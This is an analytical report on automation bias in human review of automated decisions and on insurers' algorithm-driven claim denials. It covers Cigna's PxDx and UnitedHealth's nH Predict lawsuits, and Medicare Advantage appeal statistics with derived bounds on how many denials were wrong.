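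A first judgement also does not help if the reviewer later abandons it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI support. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. These switches corrected 29 errors and introduced 38, so the experts would have made nine fewer errors without them.

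The paper reports this as an automation bias rate of about 7%, or 38 out of 560. The denominator includes all the assessments in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so the rate looks more reassuring beside the radiologists' results than it should. If the AI had wrongly contradicted the expert in 100 cases, for example, the experts would have given in to it in 38% of them.

Another trial varied whether doctors received the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Everett and colleagues (2026) found doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources in either order. Doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. An insurer would still need to know whether having reviewers decide before they see the AI's opinion catches enough extra errors to justify the time it takes.

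#### Explanations

Half of the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. An alert clinician could have noticed from these images that the biased model relied on bones instead of lungs. The biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points without the images and 9.1 points with them, but Physician's Weekly (2023) reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

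Written explanations can make human review worse by giving the reviewer a reason to agree with the machine, even when both the reason and the decision are wrong. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

The research in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations reduce blind reliance on AI when they make checking its output much easier than solving the problem unaided. If a denial gives the reason "no previous X-ray on file", the reviewer can open the file and look. If the only reason given is that similar patients went home after 16.6 days, she has to examine the whole case to check whether this patient is ready. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people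 defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. Insurers could therefore make explanations more useful by linking each reason to a specific page of the record.

#### Training and second reviewers

In a later aviation study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is encouraging for the review of denials, where the reviewer's main task is to reject bad recommendations. However, the doctors in Pakistan had AI training and were still vulnerable. KAUST's abstract mentions a separate trial in which a course in AI literacy raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. Such training can be useful, but a doctor who learns to get good answers from an AI may still not recognise its mistakes.

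The aviation study also found that crews of two were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong instructions and to miss problems the computer had not flagged. Requiring a second person to sign a denial may therefore add cost without catching more errors. The child protection teams did better, perhaps because their members looked up different sources and discussed what they found. Two doctors who read the same software summary would be more like the flight crews.

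#### Accountability

*Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on responsibility for algorithmic decisions, summarises research in which people who felt accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly and used more information. But when Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable, this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

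If so, a rule that makes the reviewer legally responsible may do little on its own. It also matters whether the reviewer has to answer for confirming the machine's decisions or only for reversing them.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, pilots, doctors, caseworkers, recruiters and bankers. None of them decided real insurance claims or moderated posts for a platform as part of the experiments. Content moderators judge short items in quick succession, so results from doctors who had detailed patient histories to read may not apply to moderators.

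Errors were also unusually common. The AI was wrong about 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, and half of the predictions in the pneumonia experiment came from a biased model. If an insurer's software is wrong about one proposal in fifty, its reviewers will see long runs of correct denials and have little reason to keep looking for errors. They could then catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did, even if they are equally skilled.

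Time pressure and fatigue are easier to study, but only over short periods. The pathology experts gave in to wrong advice about 7% of the time with or without time limits, but when they did, their estimates were further off under time limits. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers answered faster as the test went on, and 37% failed a question designed to check their attention. The researchers kept these participants in the main results because caseworkers' attention is also divided at work. Still, answering 45 questions is very different from working under a daily quota for months.

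The experiments also made people look at the machine's output, which real workers may stop doing. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, in which use tended to decline. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, which reports a trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors without it. This is evidence against wholesale copying in that setting, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious error. People may also be more careful when a real patient or child could suffer, so laboratory results could overstate automation bias.

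For denials, the most important omission from these experiments is employer pressure. Gaudeul and colleagues paid their professionals for choosing well, but interviews with 13 of them afterwards gave some evidence about this pressure. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted.

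The Allegheny screeners had less of this conflict than a doctor at an insurer, whose employer has to pay for the treatment when she reverses a denial. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it introduced the tool, apparently as many as its resources allowed. A screener who disagreed with a score could change which families the county investigated without adding to the total.

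## Insurers' internal records and the lawsuits over them

Cigna's medical directors receive a monthly spreadsheet showing how fast they have cleared their PxDx cases. None of the experiments on automation bias put people under this kind of pressure. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum saw the spreadsheet and other internal records, which show in unusual detail how an insurer's doctors handled automated denials. Policyholders have since sued Cigna over PxDx and UnitedHealth over nH Predict, which predicts how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility. Both insurers have had to hand over many more documents, but neither case has reached trial.

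### From a mismatched code to a signed denial

Before an insurer denies a claim on medical grounds, a nurse typically screens it and a medical director reviews it. Former executives told ProPublica that this can cost a few hundred dollars per claim, about as much as many routine tests. Cigna found it less expensive to pay cheap claims than to review them. In 2010 it brought in Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who advised insurers on saving money. His team drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the illnesses for which Cigna would accept each one.

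When the codes on a claim don't match Cigna's list, a medical director signs the denial in a batch. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that a batch of 50 denials took only about ten seconds.

A mismatch may mean that the patient didn't need the test. It may also mean that the doctor's office chose a code that isn't on the list, or that the reason for the test appears only in the medical notes. A reviewer who sees only the codes can't tell which. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

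A 2014 presentation shows how Cigna decided what to put on the list. The company was then paying every claim, without looking at patients' files, for an autonomic nervous system test that can detect nerve damage from diabetes. Officials estimated that adding the test to PxDx would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. They acknowledged that this would "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test.

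Some of those 17,800 claims may have been for conditions in which the test is useless, so the estimate doesn't show that the denials were wrong. But Cigna made the estimate before any doctor had seen the claims. That makes sense only if the company expected its doctors to confirm nearly everything the software proposed, or had already allowed for a known number of overrides. ProPublica reported no sign of such an allowance.

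### How much time the doctors had

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the records. The doctor who signed Nick van Terheyden's letter denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. The table shows how long 60,000 cases would take to review at different speeds, and how many doctors would be needed if each spent 160 hours a month on them.

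| Time per case | Total hours | Full-time doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 20 | One eighth of one |
| 9.6 seconds | 160 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 1,000 | About 6 |
| 5 minutes | 5,000 | About 31 |

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure. But the monthly count alone rules out careful review, because a doctor who did nothing else all month would still have had less than ten seconds per case. To rebut this, Cigna would have to show that the count is wrong or that other people did the reviewing. The former doctors said the spreadsheet's PxDx column counts denials. If it also includes approvals, the doctor denied fewer claims but had no more time for each case. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

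In the first two months of 2022, the same doctor rejected 121,000 claims, and two colleagues handled more than 80,000 and more than 63,000. If the company-wide total covers the same two months, these three people account for most of it. Reviewing 300,000 claims for five minutes each would have required about 78 full-time doctors. Muney told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors, and called it an "administrative hassle".

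A former Cigna executive who helped conceive PxDx said that he and others thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but that the company's lawyers approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. The regulator was responding to a reporter's description of PxDx and had not investigated it.

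### Why cheap claims became worth denying

The earlier formula for the cost of a denial left out the cost of reviewing the claim in the first place. Call that cost r. The insurer's expected cost of denying is then

r + a(uV + k),

where a is the share of patients who appeal, u the share of appeals that succeed, V the price of the care and k the cost of handling an appeal. One Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose a test costs $350, every appeal succeeds and each appeal costs Cigna $300. The appeals then add only 0.05 × $650 = $32.50 to the average denial.

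If an ordinary review costs $300, denying the claim costs $332.50 and saves just $17.50. If the doctor spends about a second on the claim, the review costs almost nothing and the saving rises to about $317. Almost all of the saving in this example comes from dropping the ordinary review, which fits Muney's explanation that Cigna had paid small claims because checking them cost too much.

A court that required a full review might therefore lead Cigna to go back to paying such claims. But if the court required only a five-minute check of the medical record, Cigna could still save money by denying a $350 test, because five minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour costs $12.50. The argument that proper review is unaffordable therefore depends heavily on how much work a proper review involves.

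Muney said that PxDx has "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars". Cigna Healthcare said in 2023 that PxDx covered about 50 tests and procedures. If it saved $2.4 million a year on each, the figure for the nerve test, Cigna would save $120 million a year, or $1.2 billion in a decade. PxDx may save much more on some common blood tests, so Muney's figure is possible, but the published records don't establish it.

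### Cigna's account of the process

Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx automatically pays claims with the correct diagnosis codes and was created to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings". It also said the reviews take place after treatment and so don't stop anyone from receiving care.

Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, disputed that the purpose was faster payment. "They were paying all these claims before. Then they weren't," he told ProPublica. His company now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, so he has an interest in the matter. The presentation on the nerve test supports his account, since Cigna could hardly speed up payment of claims it was already paying without review. But automatic payment would have been an improvement for a test that Cigna's staff had previously checked by hand.

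Cigna described its process more fully in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (Danas and Tishyevich, 2025), a court filing in which lawyers for both sides set out their clients' positions. Cigna says its medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and approve the denial if they agree with it. It also says that evidence will show the 1.2-second figure to be inaccurate.

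Cigna's description does not mention the patient's medical record. Even if the description is right, the medical director can check only whether the software applied the policy correctly to the codes, which software rarely gets wrong. She can't check whether the codes describe the patient accurately or whether the patient has a good reason to be an exception to the policy. Cigna says its medical directors "can and would" overturn a denial if an appeal supplied such information, but it estimates that 95% of people never appeal.

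In the same document, Cigna quotes ProPublica's article in its own defence. The quoted sentence states that PxDx simply allowed the company to cheaply identify claims that "it had a right to deny". That sentence is part of the article's account of how Muney explained the system he had built, not a finding by the reporters that the denials were correct.

In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admitted using the PxDx process to speed up payment for common, low-cost tests and to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. But it counts the doctor's approval as part of that process, so it did not concede that the software makes the decision.

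Cigna says that most of its contracts with doctors and hospitals in its network forbid them to bill patients for what it refuses to pay. If so, the doctor's practice often bears the loss from a wrong denial. Patients who went outside the network may have been billed, and some inside it may have been billed by mistake. The lawsuit will have to establish, among other things, how many patients actually paid.

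### What the court has decided about PxDx

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other members of Cigna plans sued in California in July 2023, four months after ProPublica's article. Their complaint repeats the article's figures of 300,000 denials and 1.2 seconds, so it is not independent evidence for either. Cigna asked the US District Court for the Eastern District of California to dismiss the case, and the court ruled on that request in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). When ruling on such a motion, a judge generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decide whether the alleged conduct would violate the law.

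The judge considered evidence on whether PxDx had handled the plaintiffs' claims. A Cigna medical officer swore that patients and their doctors always receive a separate letter after a PxDx denial. The officer found no such letters for three of the six plaintiffs, including Kisting-Leung. The plaintiffs argued that Cigna routinely conceals its use of PxDx, but offered no evidence. The judge therefore found no genuine dispute that the three claims had not gone through PxDx, and dismissed those patients' complaints about it.

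This finding rests on Cigna's records and its account of its own letters, because the two sides had not yet exchanged documents. It is still a finding of fact against the plaintiffs. It also shows how hard it is for a patient to tell from a denial whether software or a person made it.

According to the complaint, Cigna informed Randall Rentsch by letter in 2016 that PxDx had reviewed one of his claims, but he learned about the practice only from ProPublica's article in 2023. The judge ruled that two of his legal claims came too late, but let the third go ahead because its time limit depended on what Rentsch actually knew. Cigna has since denied sending him the letter.

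None of the plaintiffs has won a ruling that Cigna owed them money for a test. The judge dismissed that part of the lawsuit for all six because they had not identified which terms of their plans covered the treatments. Kisting-Leung had quoted Cigna's coverage policy on ultrasound scans, but an insurer's internal policy is not the same as the plan. The judge allowed the plaintiffs to correct the complaint, but they chose not to.

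The surviving claims concern who made the decision. According to the complaint, Cigna's plans promise that a medical director will determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors use PxDx. The judge held that the promise does not permit an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He considered Cigna's reading unreasonable even under the standard most favourable to the company.

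This ruling interprets the plan's wording and will be useful to other patients with similar plans. It remains an allegation that Cigna's doctors did no more than push a button. The judge also accepted, for now, that PxDx violated a California law that lets only a licensed physician or another competent professional deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

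Cigna argued that ERISA, the federal law on employers' health plans, overrode the California law. But ERISA does not override state laws that regulate insurance, and the judge held that the physician requirement is one of them. He reasoned that Californians can no longer accept decisions by software in exchange for a lower premium. He added that the requirement probably makes insurers pay more claims, though he based this on the plaintiffs' allegations rather than data. Cigna did not separately argue that ERISA's own remedies exclude the state claim, so another insurer could still make that argument.

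### Three million possible members

Hoff (2026) reports in Law360 that on 30 October 2026 the remaining plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people in the same position, arguing that a class action was the only realistic way to handle the case. Few people would hire their own lawyer over a test that cost a few hundred dollars.

To succeed, the plaintiffs have to show that the members' claims have enough in common. They say Cigna applied the same process to all of them. Cigna replies that every test has its own coverage policy, that some members appealed and others didn't, and that many never received a bill.

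Both arguments have some force, but they address different wrongs. The same evidence about PxDx could settle whether a doctor made the decision for all 3 million people, but somebody has to look at each patient's case to decide whether Cigna refused to pay for a necessary test. The surviving claims are mostly about the lack of a doctor's decision, which helps the plaintiffs. Their request for an order to stop Cigna from using PxDx this way also fits a class action well, but their request for money is harder to decide for everyone at once.

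The court will have far more evidence than ProPublica had. Morbey and Nicholson (2026), also lawyers for the two sides, report in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages. By August 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers had begun to question Cigna's witnesses under oath, and only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as named plaintiffs. The two sides share this evidence-gathering with a similar Connecticut lawsuit, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*. Their proposed timetable would give Cigna until January 2027 to oppose class certification and the plaintiffs until March to reply. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

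### nH Predict and the rise in denials

PxDx proposes a denial and a doctor signs it, so logs of the signing are good evidence of what the doctor did. nH Predict's influence is harder to trace because its prediction may affect staff long before anyone decides to stop paying. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described a case with a projection of 16.6 days and a denial on day 17. The dates look suspicious, but a single case can't show whether the staff followed the prediction or independently concluded that the patient was ready to leave.

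The tool belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth acquired. naviHealth's care coordinators deal with patients and facilities, and its medical directors review cases. Both can take part in deciding whether to issue a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which a patient receives when coverage is about to end. UnitedHealth says thousands of its current and former employees have been involved in such decisions.

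In an order on the exchange of evidence, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) relied on the Subcommittee's October 2024 report. According to the court's summary of the report, UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The court cited the increase to explain why older documents were relevant, but did not find that the tool had caused the increase.

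The software may not have caused the rise in the denial rate. UnitedHealth started using naviHealth's services and software at the same time, so a change in staff or procedures could have raised the rate even if the software's predictions had no effect. A UnitedHealth witness also swore that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for two types of post-acute care provider, inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to contradict her.

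Suppose half of the requests are for nursing facilities, where staff have the tool, and half are for other facilities. If denials rise from 10% to 12% in nursing facilities and from 10% to 30% elsewhere, the combined rate more than doubles, from 10% to 21%. Yet the tool can account for at most a tenth of that increase. If the two increases were swapped, the tool would be a much more likely cause.

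Comparing facilities with and without nH Predict would be one of the better ways to test its effect. The court refused the plaintiffs' request for documents about policies at facilities without it, because they had given no evidence that the documents could matter to their contract claims. That makes sense for a contract dispute, but it leaves the case without this comparison.

### A case about UnitedHealth's own promise

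The estate of Gene Lokken and others sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023. Georgetown Law, which tracks health care lawsuits, lists their original claims as breach of contract, breach of the implied duty of good faith, unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith. In February 2025 the judge let the contract claims proceed (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). Federal law displaced several of the others.

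The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The judge therefore did not need to apply the federal Medicare rules to assess whether the company had kept to those terms. When UnitedHealth sought clarification, he limited the claims to breaches of those documents.

The Cigna case also depends partly on a promise about who decides claims. Patients can easily lose the rights such promises give them, because an insurer can remove the promises from next year's documents. Laws that require a professional to review denials would still apply, but patients can't always sue under them.

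UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to make coverage determinations, so it objected that some of the plaintiffs' requests for information about the tool rested on a "faulty premise". In August 2025 it asked the court to settle this first, by examining only whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. If UnitedHealth is right, that would have ended the lawsuit quickly and cheaply. The court refused because it considered the facts about the named plaintiffs and the wider practice too closely connected to separate. In the March 2026 order, it deferred the question of whether nH Predict determines coverage.

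The order required UnitedHealth to hand over several kinds of records that could help to answer it:

- documents from 2017 onwards about how it decides claims for skilled nursing facilities, so that the plaintiffs can compare practice before and after the tool arrived;
- documents about nH Predict's goals and expected benefits, and about whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions;
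- documents about the savings on post-acute care that UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth;
- performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care;
- records of what UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board did to oversee the tool.

The personnel records may matter most because they could show whether managers judged coordinators by how closely patients' stays matched nH Predict's prediction. If the records show that they did not, UnitedHealth's claim that the tool does not determine coverage becomes more believable.

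The court did not require UnitedHealth to produce nH Predict's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, because it was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. The plaintiffs will therefore find it difficult to measure for themselves how often the tool is wrong, and the lawsuit may not reveal its error rate.

### What a missing review is worth

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 14 September 2026 for the plaintiffs' experts to submit their evidence in support of a class action. Shortly before that date, the two sides began to argue about how to calculate damages. The plaintiffs' main theory is that members paid for insurance with human review, received insurance without it, and so overpaid. The plaintiffs call this overpayment a price premium.

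Under this theory, a patient whose claim was correctly denied can still have a loss, because she too paid for a review she didn't get. Schwarcz argues that a correct denial can still be a wrong, and the theory treats that wrong as a financial loss. It is difficult to estimate how much less people would have paid for a policy without human review. The plaintiffs asked for the bids in which UnitedHealth explains its prices to Medicare, and they have kept ordinary damages for breach of contract as an alternative.

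On 10 August 2026, UnitedHealth asked for permission to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices a regulator has approved. If the doctrine applied to Medicare Advantage premiums, it could defeat the price-premium theory without the court ruling on how UnitedHealth uses nH Predict.

The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). The deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. UnitedHealth says it did not understand the damages theory well enough until 2026, while the plaintiffs say they had explained it since the first complaint. Their better point is that UnitedHealth told them in writing on 14 May that it planned to use the defence, then waited almost three months to ask the court. It spent part of that time trying to get their consent.

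If the court allows the defence, the plaintiffs want to find out what UnitedHealth disclosed to state and federal agencies, and whether anyone at those agencies reviewed the disclosures. They cite an earlier case in which the doctrine did not protect an insurer that had kept the disputed practice from the regulator. UnitedHealth might then have to show that Medicare officials knew about nH Predict's role when they approved the company's prices.

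## What appeal results reveal about health insurance denials

Appeals give some indication of how often denials by UnitedHealth and other insurers are wrong, because an appeal makes the insurer review its decision. The lawsuit over nH Predict may never show this for UnitedHealth. In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published two studies of denials and appeals at 19 Medicare Advantage insurers, which together covered 86% of the people in such plans. Both studies looked at June 2024 requests for care after a hospital stay.

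HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which give intensive therapy (for example, after a stroke), and long-term care hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions. Both cost more than skilled nursing facilities. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarizes the main results and adds what traditional Medicare paid for an average stay in 2023. The last two rows of the table are calculated by multiplying values from the other rows.

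| | Skilled nursing | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment per stay | $16,000 | $24,000 | $43,000 |
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appealed denials overturned | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| All denials overturned | 17.1% | 13.3% | 13.0% |
| Denials overturned per 1,000 requests | 21 | 72 | 84 |

The overturn rate was 95%, and patients who needed one of the more expensive kinds of care were three to four times as likely to get a denial that the insurer later reversed. Skilled nursing appeals took six days on average, usually while the patient waited in hospital, according to *New OIG findings underscore barriers to SNF care in Medicare Advantage* by LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes and other providers of care for older people.

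### From appealed denials to all denials

An overturn rate of 95% does not mean that 95% of skilled nursing denials were wrong, because nobody appealed the other 82%. Let a be the appeal rate and u the overturn rate. If every reversal marks an error and every denial upheld on appeal was correct, the share of all denials that were wrong lies between

au and 1 − a(1 − u).

The share of skilled nursing denials that were wrong is between 17.1% (0.18 × 0.95), if every unappealed denial was correct, and 99.1% (1 − 0.18 × 0.05), if every unappealed denial was wrong. The range is 13.3% to 82.3% for inpatient rehabilitation and 13.0% to 77.0% for long-term hospitals. These ranges overlap so much that the appeal results can't show which kind of request insurers decide worst.

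Narrowing the range requires some idea of who appeals. If a wrong denial is k times as likely to lead to an appeal as a correct one, the share of wrong denials, e, satisfies

e / (1 − e) = (1 / k) × u / (1 − u).

The next table gives e for several values of k.

| A wrong denial's chance of an appeal, compared with a correct one's | Skilled nursing | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term hospital |
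|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 97% | 60% | 53% |
| The same | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Twice | 90% | 27% | 22% |
| Three times | 86% | 20% | 16% |
| Ten times | 66% | Impossible | Impossible |

The last two entries are impossible because they would put the share of wrong denials below the share that insurers are known to have reversed. For skilled nursing, the estimate stays high unless patients and their doctors are very good at choosing which denials to appeal. The estimates for the other two fall quickly even if patients and doctors are only moderately good at choosing.

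Commentators often apply the overturn rate to all denials, including those never appealed. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Half of Denials Get Reversed*, for instance, concludes that at least half of the care people give up on was medically necessary, because patients win about half of their appeals. That would follow only if the people who gave up had cases as strong as those of the people who appealed.

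### Who appeals and who gives up

The overturn rate on appeal is probably higher than the error rate among all denials, because appealing takes work and a doctor who knows the coverage rules is more likely to do it for a patient who clearly meets them. Providers can appeal for Medicare Advantage patients, and hospitals have their own reason to do so, since a patient waiting for a transfer takes up a bed that someone else could use.

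Ignorance of the right to appeal reduces the number of appeals, but it doesn't bias the overturn rate if it is equally common among people with strong and weak cases. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), only one in ten insured adults who had had an insurance problem in the past year had filed a formal appeal. Just 40% believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. People with Medicare were more likely to know of this right (58%) than people with Affordable Care Act marketplace plans (34%).

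The bias would be in the opposite direction if the people with the strongest cases were the least able to pursue them. This could happen with permanent nursing home residents. Insurers denied 40% of these residents' requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11% of everyone else's. According to LeadingAge, some insurers argued that the residents could get occasional nursing or therapy back at their nursing home, and others argued that people with severe cognitive impairment might not be able to participate meaningfully in daily therapy. These can be good reasons in individual cases, but insurers could also apply them as blanket rules, and a resident with dementia who was wrongly denied may depend entirely on someone else to notice the mistake.

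Some people give up after losing one or two appeals. The Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) describes Amy Smith, a teacher in Kentucky with a rare bile duct cancer. Her insurer, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas, paid for extensive tests to see whether she was eligible for a liver transplant. Her doctors concluded that she was, but the insurer refused several times to cover it. Her husband recalled thinking that they were finished. Smith eventually won with help from Claimable, a company that uses AI to write appeal letters, and received the transplant in May. The insurer did not address questions about her case. If she had stopped earlier, her denial would have been counted as correct in the appeal statistics, so even the upper bounds above may not hold.

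### Reversals that don't mark a mistake

The lower bound has a problem too, since an insurer can reverse a denial that was reasonable at the time. Insurers most often cite missing paperwork. AHIP, their trade association, told Healthcare Dive that the inspector general had ignored how many denials result from problems such as doctors submitting incorrect information. An executive at Duly Health and Care, an Illinois medical practice, gave this some support when she attributed about 60% of the practice's successful appeals to administrative problems, such as records missing from the request, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

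If that share applied to skilled nursing, only 40% of the reversals would reflect a disagreement about medical need, and the lower bound would fall from 17.1% to 6.8%. But the share is one practice's estimate across many kinds of care, so it doesn't establish the figure for nursing facilities. An "administrative" problem also isn't necessarily the fault of the doctor's office. In its 2022 audit of Medicare Advantage denials, HHS OIG found that insurers had said some prior authorization requests had too little documentation, although the inspector general's physicians judged the patients' existing medical records sufficient.

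Health insurance denials have two error rates. One is the share of denials that were wrong given what was in the file, and the other is the share of denied patients who were entitled to the care. A denial reversed after the hospital sends a missing therapy note counts towards the second rate but not the first. Only the first measures how often reviewers overlooked something in the file. The second matters more to patients, and reviewers with enough time could reduce it by phoning hospitals for missing notes.

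An insurer may also reverse a denial to avoid a worse outcome. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial on appeal, the case goes to an independent review entity, and KFF points out that a loss there hurts the plan's star rating. Giving in costs the insurer V, the price of the care. If the independent reviewer would overturn the denial with probability p, and each such loss does S worth of damage to the ratings, fighting costs an average of

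p(V + S).

Suppose p is 50% and S is $20,000, both invented figures, and V is Medicare's average payment for each type of care. Fighting over a skilled nursing stay then costs the insurer $18,000 and giving in costs $16,000, so it does better to give in. For a long-term hospital stay, fighting costs $31,500 and giving in costs $43,000, so the insurer fights. Inpatient rehabilitation is close, at $22,000 to fight and $24,000 to give in. The insurer would give in on the nursing stay even if it was confident its original decision was right.

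UnitedHealth appears to have had a policy of granting appeals. It received 42% of the skilled nursing appeals and reversed 99.7% of those denials, according to Healthcare Dive. Either almost every patient who appealed had been wrongly denied, or the company was barely using appeals to separate valid claims from invalid ones. An appeal that always succeeds gives no more information about a case than a first review that always confirms the software's decision. The other insurers together still reversed about 92% of the denials appealed to them, so Healthcare Dive overstates UnitedHealth's effect when it attributes the high overall rate largely to that company.

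### Why overturn rates differ so much

The insurer's incentive to give in could explain much of the gap between skilled nursing and the more expensive care. Appeal rates may explain another part. Patients and providers appealed twice as large a share of long-term hospital denials as of skilled nursing denials, probably because much more money was at stake, and the additional appeals may have been weaker. This can't explain the whole gap, because even if people had appealed only 18% of the long-term hospital denials, including every one that insurers in fact reversed, the overturn rate would have been 72%, still well below 95%.

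The medical question may also be harder. Someone who cannot go home after a hip operation needs some kind of care, and a skilled nursing facility is often the cheapest place to get it. A request for a long-term hospital also raises the question of whether a cheaper facility would do. AHIP argues that the cost and quality of post-acute care vary widely and that this variation is well documented, so insurers have reason to check these requests closely. High denial rates could therefore reflect sensible checks, excessive ones, or some of each.

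Differences between insurers are harder to justify, since all of them have to follow Medicare's coverage rules. Overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%, with Humana lowest and Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan highest, according to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that summarises the findings. For long-term hospitals, the blog gives rates of 69% for Elevance and 10% for CVS. But CVS overturned more than 80% of appealed rehabilitation denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, so it was not consistently strict or lenient about appeals.

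Some of these rates are based on few cases. TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* reports about 2,100 long-term hospital denials, which implies roughly 750 appeals across 19 insurers, so a small insurer's overturn rate could change a lot from month to month. The rehabilitation figures are more reliable because they are based on about 10,500 denials and more than 3,000 appeals.

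The use of contractors may explain part of the variation. According to TechTarget, the inspector general suggested that an insurer and its contractor may have different procedures or interpret Medicare's rules differently. An appeal then replaces the contractor's interpretation with the insurer's. If the insurer's interpretation is correct, the insurer could tell the contractor to apply it from the start, sparing the patient the appeal.

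### The wider figures, and a check on them

Across all kinds of care, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. These include partial denials, such as approving only 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that patients or providers appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those, at least in part. If every denial had been appealed, insurers would therefore have overturned between 9.3% (if none of the unappealed denials would have been overturned) and 97.8% (if all of them would have been).

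UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of prior authorization requests and Elevance 4.2%, but UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per enrollee and Elevance 3.0, so their denials per enrollee were almost the same. Insurers that require prior authorization less often tend to deny a larger share of requests, perhaps because they require it only for doubtful services. Centene denied 12.3% of requests and then reversed 95.5% of the denials that people appealed.

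The inspector general's 2022 audit estimated the share of denials across Medicare Advantage that were wrong, whether or not they were appealed. Its experts judged 13% of prior authorization denials and 18% of payment denials to be errors, according to the American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022). Insurers had applied clinical criteria not in Medicare's rules, asked for unnecessary documents, and made mistakes in manual and computerised reviews.

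The 13% is close to the lower bound of 9.3% for 2024. If both figures described the same denials and every reversal marked an error, people would have appealed about 71% of the wrong denials and under 3% of the correct ones. It is implausible that people would pick out the wrong denials so accurately when so few appeal at all. Many reversals probably followed new documents or the insurer giving in, and the physicians would not have counted those denials as errors. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years, but it is a strong reason not to treat the 80% overturn rate as an error rate.

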